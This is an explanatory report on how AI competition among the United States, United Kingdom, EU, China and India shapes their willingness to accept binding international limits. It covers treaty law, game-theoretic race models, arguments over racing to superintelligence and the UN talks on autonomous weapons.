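# Competition among the United States, United Kingdom, European Union, China and India in AI and its effect on international law

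## The five powers and what it means to be bound

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing software, translating or planning. Governments now treat it as a source of economic and military power. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union (EU), China and India compete in AI, and in various combinations they also negotiate rules for it in UN weapons talks, at summits and in direct contacts between Washington and Beijing. Competition makes states reluctant to accept rules, because a state that accepts a limit may lose ground to one that does not. It can also give them a reason to negotiate, because a treaty is one of the few peaceful ways to hold a rival back. This report examines which effect is stronger and how often competition is the real cause of an outcome.

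International law consists of the rules that states accept as binding between them. Most of it comes from treaties, which bind only the states that join them, and from custom, which grows out of consistent practice that states regard as legally required. Much of it already covers AI. For example, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to an army that uses an AI system to pick targets, as it would with any other weapon. It is unclear whether states will accept new limits written for AI.

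### Five unequal competitors

In late November 2026 the United States had 72% of the world's AI chip computing power, China 9.9%, the EU's 27 members together 5.1% and the UK 1.2%, according to EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026). The tracker does not list India separately. The research group Epoch AI gives the same American and Chinese shares in *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and domestic production data. The gap in private investment is wider, with the American total in 2025 at 23 times China's, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). The table includes these figures and the number of "notable" models, which are hand-picked for being technically advanced, historically significant or much cited.

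| | AI chip computing power, 2026 | Notable models, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 50 | $285.9 billion |
| China | 9.9% | 30 | $12.4 billion |
| EU | 5.1% | 1 (France) | $4.4 billion in France, $3.9 billion in Germany |
| UK | 1.2% | 1 | $5.9 billion |
| India | no separate figure | none listed | $4.1 billion |

Some of these figures are incomplete or uncertain. The investment column leaves out state money, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Chatham House, the London policy institute, puts Chinese AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion, about eight times the private total. China's computing power is also hard to count because some of its chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the country's computing power through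 2025, with a wide margin of error.

Location is also a poor guide to control. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a firm has its headquarters from where its work happens, and warn that neither alone gives a government control. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, wherever the machines are located. A limit on computing would therefore heavily affect American companies even where it applied outside the United States.

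The gap in model quality is much narrower than the gap in chips. The most capable models, known as frontier AI, come from American firms. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. The gap sounds larger when measured in time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Both measures can be right, since models released many months apart may score within a few points of each other on a test. Officials can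 therefore quote the percentages to stress the danger from China or the months to stress the American lead.

The United States wants to lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described AI as a strategic contest with China and predicted that his country would have 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). China also wants to lead, and to protect itself against being cut off from supplies. It is ahead in research papers, citations and patents, but Epoch AI finds it 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. J.P. Singh's team at George Mason University used computers to compare the national AI strategies of more than 70 countries and found that the American and Chinese texts resembled no other country's. Singh (2026), in *Global cooperation on AI governance under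 way*, describes both as centred on global dominance, research and scientific expertise.

The EU seeks autonomy, meaning enough AI capacity of its own that American or Chinese suppliers cannot dictate terms. Europeans use AI about as much as Americans do, but the EU has only 5% as many AI chips per person as the United States. According to Singh, member states' strategies try to balance competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, though Chatham House sees the balance moving towards competitiveness.

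The UK has specialised in security. In 2023 it announced a state institute to test advanced models, with £100 million in funding over two years, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Chatham House notes that the government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting US investment.

India's priority is development. Its government's 10,372 crore rupee (roughly $1 billion) IndiaAI Mission subsidises chips for start-ups and researchers. The first round of bidding covered 18,693 chips and the latest adds 10,000, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The first batch equals about a thousandth of world capacity, yet an official told the newspaper that domestic demand was too weak to use it all. The government is also supporting 20 home-grown models, one of them with 105 billion parameters (the adjustable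 numbers inside a model), according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). India influences other countries less through its models than through India Stack, its digital identity and payments system, which much of the developing world is copying.

These differences matter for treaties because each of the five would give up something different under the same limit. A cap on the largest training runs would constrain the United States and China first. India and the UK would give up little today, but India might object that a cap would keep it in last place. The EU could lose little in chips and gain a good deal if everyone adopted its rules.

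### How a state becomes bound

States make a treaty in stages, and at most of them a state can still decline to join. Negotiators first agree on a text. A government then signs it, which usually does not yet bind the state to its contents. But until a state that has signed makes clear that it will not join, it must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. When signing or ratifying, a state may add a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty enters into force under the conditions set out in its text, commonly after a set number of ratifications, and then binds only the states that have ratified it.

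Most of these rules appear in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States and India are not parties to it, but both treat much of it as customary law.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how a treaty can stall between the first stage and the last. States negotiated it in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, and the United States, China and the UK signed it in 1996. The UK ratified it in 1998, and all EU members have also ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Opponents argued, among other things, that nobody could reliably detect very small tests by a cheating rival. China has not ratified it, and India has not signed it. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including the United States, China and India, have ratified it, so it is still not in force thirty years later.

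Leaving a treaty is usually easier than joining one. Many arms treaties let a party withdraw on a few months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the state itself judges whether they have. A state can therefore leave a binding instrument, but only publicly and after a delay, which gives the other parties time to react.

Unlike the other four powers, the EU is a group of states. It has its own legal personality and can join treaties in fields where its members have given it powers, such as trade and single market rules. The Council, where the member governments sit, decides whether to sign and conclude a treaty, in most important cases with the European Parliament's consent. National security remains with the members, so the EU can act as one party to a treaty on AI products, but its 27 governments decide for themselves on a weapons treaty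 and may disagree.

In the UK, the government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by objecting. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. In India, the cabinet decides, and Parliament becomes involved if domestic law has to change.

Of the five powers, the United States has the most demanding requirement for ratifying a treaty. The president may ratify one only after two thirds of the senators present have voted for it, so 34 senators can block it even when all 100 attend. Presidents often use executive agreements instead, which bind the country under international law without a two-thirds vote but are easier to undo. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump withdrew from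 it twice. A rival negotiating with the United States therefore has to consider whether the Senate would approve a treaty, and whether anything short of one would outlast the president who made it.

### Declarations and the consensus rule

Much of what governments have agreed about AI is in non-binding declarations, which states endorse politically and can depart from without breaking international law. Whether a text is binding depends on whether the states meant to create legal duties, not on its title. The wording normally shows what they intended. A treaty uses "shall" and has clauses on ratification, while a declaration uses "resolve" or "intend".

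*The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) finds that most of the main AI governance texts of the time were voluntary, including the results of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. It lists three binding texts, which are the EU's AI Act, a Chinese measure on labelling AI-made content and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Of these, only the convention creates obligations between states. The Act and the Chinese measure are domestic laws that bind companies and officials, and the authorities that made them can repeal them without owing anything to another state.

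Even a binding treaty can be hard to enforce. No world police force compels states to keep their treaties, and international courts can hear a case only where the states concerned have accepted their jurisdiction. Csernatoni faults the Council of Europe's convention for lacking strong machinery to report on compliance. A binding text does, however, give states a shared standard. If a treaty clearly forbids an act, a rival that sees the act can call it a breach, demand that it stop, and in serious cases suspend its own obligations in return. With a declaration or a vaguely worded treaty, the two sides can keep arguing over whether either did anything wrong.

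Negotiators often work under a consensus rule, by which a decision passes only if no participating state objects. The UN talks on autonomous weapons run this way. The rule gives every state a veto, which keeps powerful states in the talks. Chatham House warns that at the UN it also pushes texts on AI towards the lowest common denominator. Supporters of a treaty can sometimes get around a veto. When India blocked consensus on the nuclear test ban in 1996, they took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but the vote could not make India join. The states whose conduct matters most may still stay outside a treaty that a majority adopts.

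### How competition could change a state's willingness

Competition could make a state refuse a limit, most familiarly through fear of falling behind. If AI brings a decisive economic or military advantage, even a short delay looks dangerous, and Chatham House observes that opponents of a slowdown often make this argument. The fear depends on an assumption about what the rival would do during the delay. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the current gap matters less than the gap that would exist if American firms slowed down. It points out that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. To that extent, slowing American firms might also slow Chinese ones.

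A state may be willing to stop if its rival stops, but still refuse because it doubts that the rival will comply. The remedy is verification, the means by which parties check on each other, but this is difficult with AI. An inspector who can copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model elsewhere. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to model weights or to the way its firms train models.

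Competition may also influence governments through domestic interests that use the rival as an argument. A company that would dislike regulation anyway can say that regulation helps China, and a ministry can defend its budget the same way. Chatham House cites reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. This spending shows that firms care about the rules, but not that their arguments about rivals sway governments.

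Two other effects work in the opposite direction. Rivals may come to see a danger that would hurt both sides whoever caused it, and a crisis may push them to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Chatham House expects AI to follow a similar path, with durable rules arriving only after a crisis has made inaction the worse choice.

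A state may also accept a limit to bind a rival. This weakens another of Chatham House's claims, that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty because it can regulate at home. American law has far less hold on Chinese firms than on American ones, and a treaty could reach both. States that expect to be the ones restricted tend to recognize this motive. India has stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because, it argues, the treaty lets five powers keep their nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else.

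Each of the five effects leads to different behaviour. A government that fears falling behind is likely to become more willing to accept limits once its rival is bound too. One that doubts others will comply is likely to take an interest in inspections. If domestic interests are using the rival as a pretext, the government will probably keep refusing even when the rival makes a good offer. A sense of shared danger is likely to grow after accidents, and a state that mainly wants to bind its rival will probably propose limits that barely restrict its own activities.

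### Four questions for each case

1. Was a binding limit on offer? If nobody put one on the table, a state's failure to accept it says little, although competition may have kept it off the table.

2. What did each of the five do? Votes, signatures, ratifications and withdrawals count for more than speeches. For the EU the answer may differ between the Union and its members.

3. Did they cite a rival as the reason? A government that does so may be sincere or may be looking for cover, and one that says nothing may still have the rival in mind.

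4. What else could explain it? Some states refuse treaties in fields where nobody is racing. In 2012 the US Senate rejected the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities by falling short of two thirds, 61 votes to 38, although American law had served as a model for it. Opponents spoke of sovereignty and parental rights. An American refusal to join an AI treaty might have the same roots, and China need not come into it.

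## What race models predict about accepting limits

A state's refusal to accept limits on AI is evidence of competition only if competition would give it a reason to refuse. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when it would. Its models leave out most of politics, but they relate a state's willingness to accept limits to a few quantities, such as how likely it thinks a disaster is and how much it trusts its rival.

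### A two-state example

Suppose two states have agreed not to race for advanced AI. The technology is worth 100. If both keep the agreement, they develop it safely and get 50 each. If either races, the winner gets all 100, but there is a probability p of a catastrophe, such as an AI system that nobody can control. In a catastrophe, neither state gets the 100 and each loses 200.

A state that races alone gets 100 with probability 1 − p and loses 200 with probability p, so it averages 100(1 − p) − 200p, or 100 − 300p. The state that kept its word gets nothing if the racer succeeds and loses 200 if there is a catastrophe, so it averages −200p. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and averages 50(1 − p) − 200p, or 50 − 250p.

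| What the states do | Payoff to state A | If p = 10% | If p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A races, B keeps it | 100 − 300p | 70 | 25 |
| A keeps it, B races | −200p | −20 | −50 |
| Both race | 50 − 250p | 25 | −12.5 |

A state gains by breaking the agreement alone if 100 − 300p is more than 50, which is true when p is below 1/6, or about 17%. If its rival races, the state also does better by racing, because 50 − 250p is more than −200p unless catastrophe is certain. So when p is below 1/6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up with less than the 50 they could have had by keeping the agreement.

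When p is above 1/6, a state gains nothing by breaking an agreement that its rival keeps. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, since neither side can do better by changing course alone. This is an assurance game, which writers on AI also call a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Each state's best choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will keep the agreement. At p = 25%, a state should keep the agreement if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. At p = 50%, the threshold falls to 20%.

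In the prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would have to deter cheating with penalties. At p = 10%, a side gains 20 by cheating, so a penalty of more than 20 would deter it if the other side always caught it. If the other side caught only half of all cheating, the penalty would have to be more than 40. In the assurance game, a treaty may only need to let each side see what the other is doing.

The example assumes that the states are identical, choose once and at the same time, care only about their own payoffs and agree on p. It also assumes that a lone racer always wins and that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Some of these assumptions matter a lot:

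- **Different estimates of the danger.** If one state puts p at 25% and the other at 10%, the second will break the agreement. The less worried state decides whether it holds.
- **Unequal shares.** A state offered only 30 under the agreement will break it unless p is above 23%, while one offered 70 will keep it from 10%. This is why a cap that froze India in last place would be hard to sell there.
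- **A worse fate for the loser.** Suppose the winner dominates the loser, which then gets −100 instead of nothing. The 1/6 threshold stays put, because a state that cheats alone never loses the race. But at p = 25% the confidence each side needs rises from 60% to 75%.

The last of these suggests a way to make restraint easier without a treaty. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States become better able to withstand a rival's AI-enabled military power, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. A state would need less trust in its rivals to hold back if it could survive losing the race.

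In practice states choose more than once, so they can threaten to retaliate. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) first model a game in which two countries each choose once, with the same two regimes as the example. They then let the countries choose again in every round until one develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. AGI ends the game, so nobody can punish a country that cheats in the last round. While AGI seems distant, the ordinary benefits of AI matter most, and cooperation can last if steady development leaves both countries better off than a mutual race. When AGI seems imminent, the threat of retaliation deters less. An agreement therefore has better prospects if it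 is made early than if both sides already think AGI is near.

### Safety as a matter of degree

States rarely face a plain choice between racing and stopping. More often they decide how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model of this choice that later authors start from. It has five ingredients:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking.
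- **Safety level (s)** runs from 0, no precautions, to 1, complete safety. Each team chooses its own.
- **Enmity (e)** runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **The number of teams (n).**
- **Information**, meaning whether teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The team with the highest capability minus caution (c − s) finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

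The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. The cut also adds a risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), or teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1, so safety falls as the number of teams or their hostility increases.

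When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, and any higher s would give the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions.

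The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, enmity, maximum capability | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams have no information. A team with no information has to consider every possible line-up of rivals, and in most of them a small cut in safety would not change who wins. A team that knows a rival is just behind also knows that a small cut could decide the race. More information usually makes the race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that full information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low, as in the third row.

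Information helps in the assurance game but can increase the danger in a race, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is keeping its promise builds trust, while knowing that it is only just behind can encourage haste. An inspection could easily reveal both. Public rankings already show how close rivals are, and by that measure the best American and Chinese systems are close enough to leave the leader little room for safety.

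The model has gaps. Teams cannot make an agreement or drop out. Enmity stops at 1, so no team ever prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. A disaster also cannot be worse than the worst way of losing. The last restriction matters most, because much of the later argument is about how bad a disaster would be.

### The case for racing

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the beliefs behind racing, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point do AI research themselves. Each advance will then speed up the next, and a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. The leader will reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and use it to build weapons and defences that can disarm even a nuclear power at low cost. This position, which strategists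 call a decisive strategic advantage, would leave the state in second place at the winner's mercy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no treaty would hold, because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see what it could gain, and breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. He also thought a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for extra safety work, then offer its rivals a deal from a position of strength. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which a state can build without ever firing and which its rival can fire back. He argues that if superintelligence is as powerful as its critics fear, building it is the same act as using it, and the side that held back would have no chance to respond.

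Another argument for racing is that researchers may need highly capable systems to learn how to control them, in which case a slower race would also slow safety work. Together, these points give a state good reason to race if it trusts its own engineers and cannot see into its rival's laboratories.

### Why self-interest might favour restraint

Ash holds that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". According to the essay that quotes Ash, this is true only if doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, mutual restraint becomes stable once the probability of doom reaches 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. At those thresholds the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, but Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout remains, because states still have to find out whether the other side is cheating.

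Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the premises of race advocates to argue against racing. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, then a state about to lose the race has a motive to attack before it does. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China doing nothing while the United States pulls ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using any lead to improve safety. They are less sure that a race would lead to war, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to strike a nuclear power.

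In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) change the racers' payoffs step by step. The payoff numbers show only the order in which a racer prefers the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
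| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Some race models assign a lower value to a mutual race because it could lead to several catastrophes, including war and misuse, and better engineering would prevent only some of them. Racing also weakens safety research. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping, and if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

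Racing alone is less valuable because a decisive advantage may require a very large lead, and large leads are hard to keep. A rival can steal the leader's model. AI companies generally rate two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and only the fifth level would stop a determined great power. A rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma, so the dangers alone do not make restraint the better choice. In the third row, racing alone only ties with mutual restraint. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only with the last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. That increase assumes that cooperation would bring large benefits of its own. A racing country is most likely to dispute this assumption, because the benefits depend on agreements that work.

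Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In the two-state example, the answer seems to depend on how much danger a second racer adds. If a second racer raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 40%, the state's payoff would be −50 if it joined the race and −20 if it stayed out.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (May 2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each side's interests. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and the harm from losing control, measured on a scale where a safe win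 is worth 1.

The formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. Both race if the harm from losing control is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is then less likely to decide the race. In the wide range between the thresholds, a pause is in both states' interests but can still fail for lack of trust.

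An unequal contest can also go wrong because the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once the cost passes about 1.4, but the laggard races until the cost passes 3.6. This counts against the idea that a big American lead would by itself make a deal easy.

The model assumes that a state that pauses can still win and that its AI is then certain to be safe, which tilts the model towards restraint. A real moratorium would offer neither a chance of winning nor certain safety, at least while it lasted. The evidence that governments are growing more worried is also dated. Roussel and colleagues cite Joe Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and the Seoul summit of 2024, all from before Donald Trump returned to office.

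### Experiments and polls

In a 1992 laboratory experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, students repeatedly played an assurance game with changing, anonymous partners. When the players could not communicate, about 97% of pairs in the later rounds ended at the safe outcome that was worse for both. When one player could announce an intended move, without being held to it, 53% reached the better outcome. When both could, 91% did. If states are in an assurance game, even a non-binding declaration might help them reach the better outcome.

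The number of participants also matters. In an experiment that John Van Huyck and colleagues published in 1990, each student's payoff depended on the least cooperative choice in the group. In groups of 14 to 16, most students were choosing the least cooperative option by the tenth round. Of the 14 pairs who stayed together, 12 reached the best outcome. By analogy, the United States and China might keep an agreement that would fail among many powers. But the students knew the exact payoffs and risked a few dollars, whereas governments have to guess at the payoffs and might be risking their survival.

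Opinion polls bear on one input to the models, the perceived severity of a disaster. Roussel and colleagues cite a finding that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In February 2026, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% that it was advancing too slowly. Neither figure shows how many would still favour holding back if China pressed on.

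### Is there a race at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, doubts that China is in the race that Americans describe. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying that promotes this story.

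Several facts support him. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers released many leading models for anyone to download. All of this would be unlikely in an all-out race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, most notably by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. And Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most capable models.

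Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies that openly aim for it. Chinese government funds have also invested heavily in AI companies. This is good evidence of ambition and commercial rivalry, but weaker evidence of a state plan to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world, which is the specific claim that Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects. Public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, however, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

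American officials talk as if they are in a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House put the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. Even if this belief is mistaken, acting on it can make it true. In the two-state example, a state that expects its rival to race does best by racing too, even if the expectation is wrong, and the rival then has to respond to a state that really is racing. So when an American official cites China as the reason for refusing a limit, the fear may be sincere even if nothing China has done justifies it.

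### Does giving up regulation buy security?

Governments that believe they are in an AI race often conclude that they must drop safety rules to win it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the Regulation Sacrifice. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security is the goal but disputes three premises: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation, and that moving faster without safeguards makes a country safer.

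He argues against a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A competitor could instead conclude that it must hurry because a lead is so easily lost. The figures also measure only test scores, and the American lead in chips is far wider. But the shrinking gap does undercut the promise of a permanent advantage that would justify giving up safeguards for good.

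Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors and that well-designed regulation can speed up development. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, where reviewers have found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI may differ because a delay of a few months matters more in a fast-moving field. The finding is also weak evidence about the effects of a cap on training, which is meant to slow development.

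His case on security is stronger. Deregulation at home does nothing to stop a rival's cyberattacks, and it removes checks that protect the country's own population, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA that someone could use to make a biological weapon. If every country drops such checks, all of them are more exposed and none has gained on the others, as in the bottom row of the two-state example. Such rules slow AI development only a little, so fear of falling behind is a poor explanation for refusing them. A government that refuses them may have misjudged the trade-off, or may be listening to companies that don't want to be regulated.

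## Autonomous weapons talks at the United Nations

Since 2014, states have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The talks began before the current competition over frontier AI, so if the same governments were already refusing limits then, that competition cannot be the only reason for their refusal. In November 2026, states had to decide whether to negotiate a binding instrument.

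### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add a protocol to it for each type of weapon. Treaty supporters often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which now has 111 parties, because it banned a weapon before any army had used it. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

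Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, after three years of informal meetings. In 2019 the group's members agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. In 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". That wording let states work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty.

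Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, led 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Delegates worked from his "rolling text", a draft he revised during the talks. By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

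### What the experts' text would ban

The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) combines bans with conditions of use. It would ban the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It would also ban using any autonomous weapon in an attack if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. States could not make, buy, stockpile or transfer the unlawful kinds, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

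All other autonomous weapons would remain legal if people exercised "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over them. The draft lists ways to do this:

- a responsible chain of command
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- a bar on the machine significantly changing its own mission parameters without a human
- a means of deactivating the weapon or making it destroy itself
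- use within a defined perimeter, against military objects only

Under these conditions a commander could send drones to attack armoured vehicles along a marked stretch of front for half an hour, but the drones could not extend the time or add lorries to their targets on their own. However, the draft introduces these measures with "should", so much of this part would be advice even if states turned it into a treaty word for word.

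The September version is weaker. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, cites the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as saying that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but is not in the final text. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the group finished, records other losses. France said that limits on machines changing their own mission parameters were missing, and Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

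The group settled on a description of the weapons after long failing to do so. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained in the final session that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. It excludes attacks in which people choose the specific targets and the timing. It would therefore cover a drone sent to find and destroy any tank in a valley, because the drone picks which tank to hit, but not a missile fired at a tank column that an officer has identified.

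### Human control or human judgement

Since 2012, US military policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not ban autonomous weapons. The ICRC and many supporters of a treaty want "meaningful human control". Control suggests that someone can steer or stop a weapon while it is operating, whereas judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides to launch it.

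Both sides of the dispute over requiring live human control have a practical point. An enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, and a gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire, so the requirement would exclude some of the most useful systems. But without live control, an officer who approved a launch an hour ago cannot know that a school bus has since driven into the area.

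The December draft joined "control" and "judgment" in one phrase. Delegates describing the September text spoke of "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to control. Italy said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the phrase as requiring constant direct human control or as setting a new legal standard. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Under such readings, an army could comply by taking enough care before launch. The governments have agreed on wording but have not settled what a soldier must still be able to do after launch.

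### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argued against new law in a speech recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). It said that humanitarian law already applies in full and needs no updating, and that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. The United States argued similarly in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

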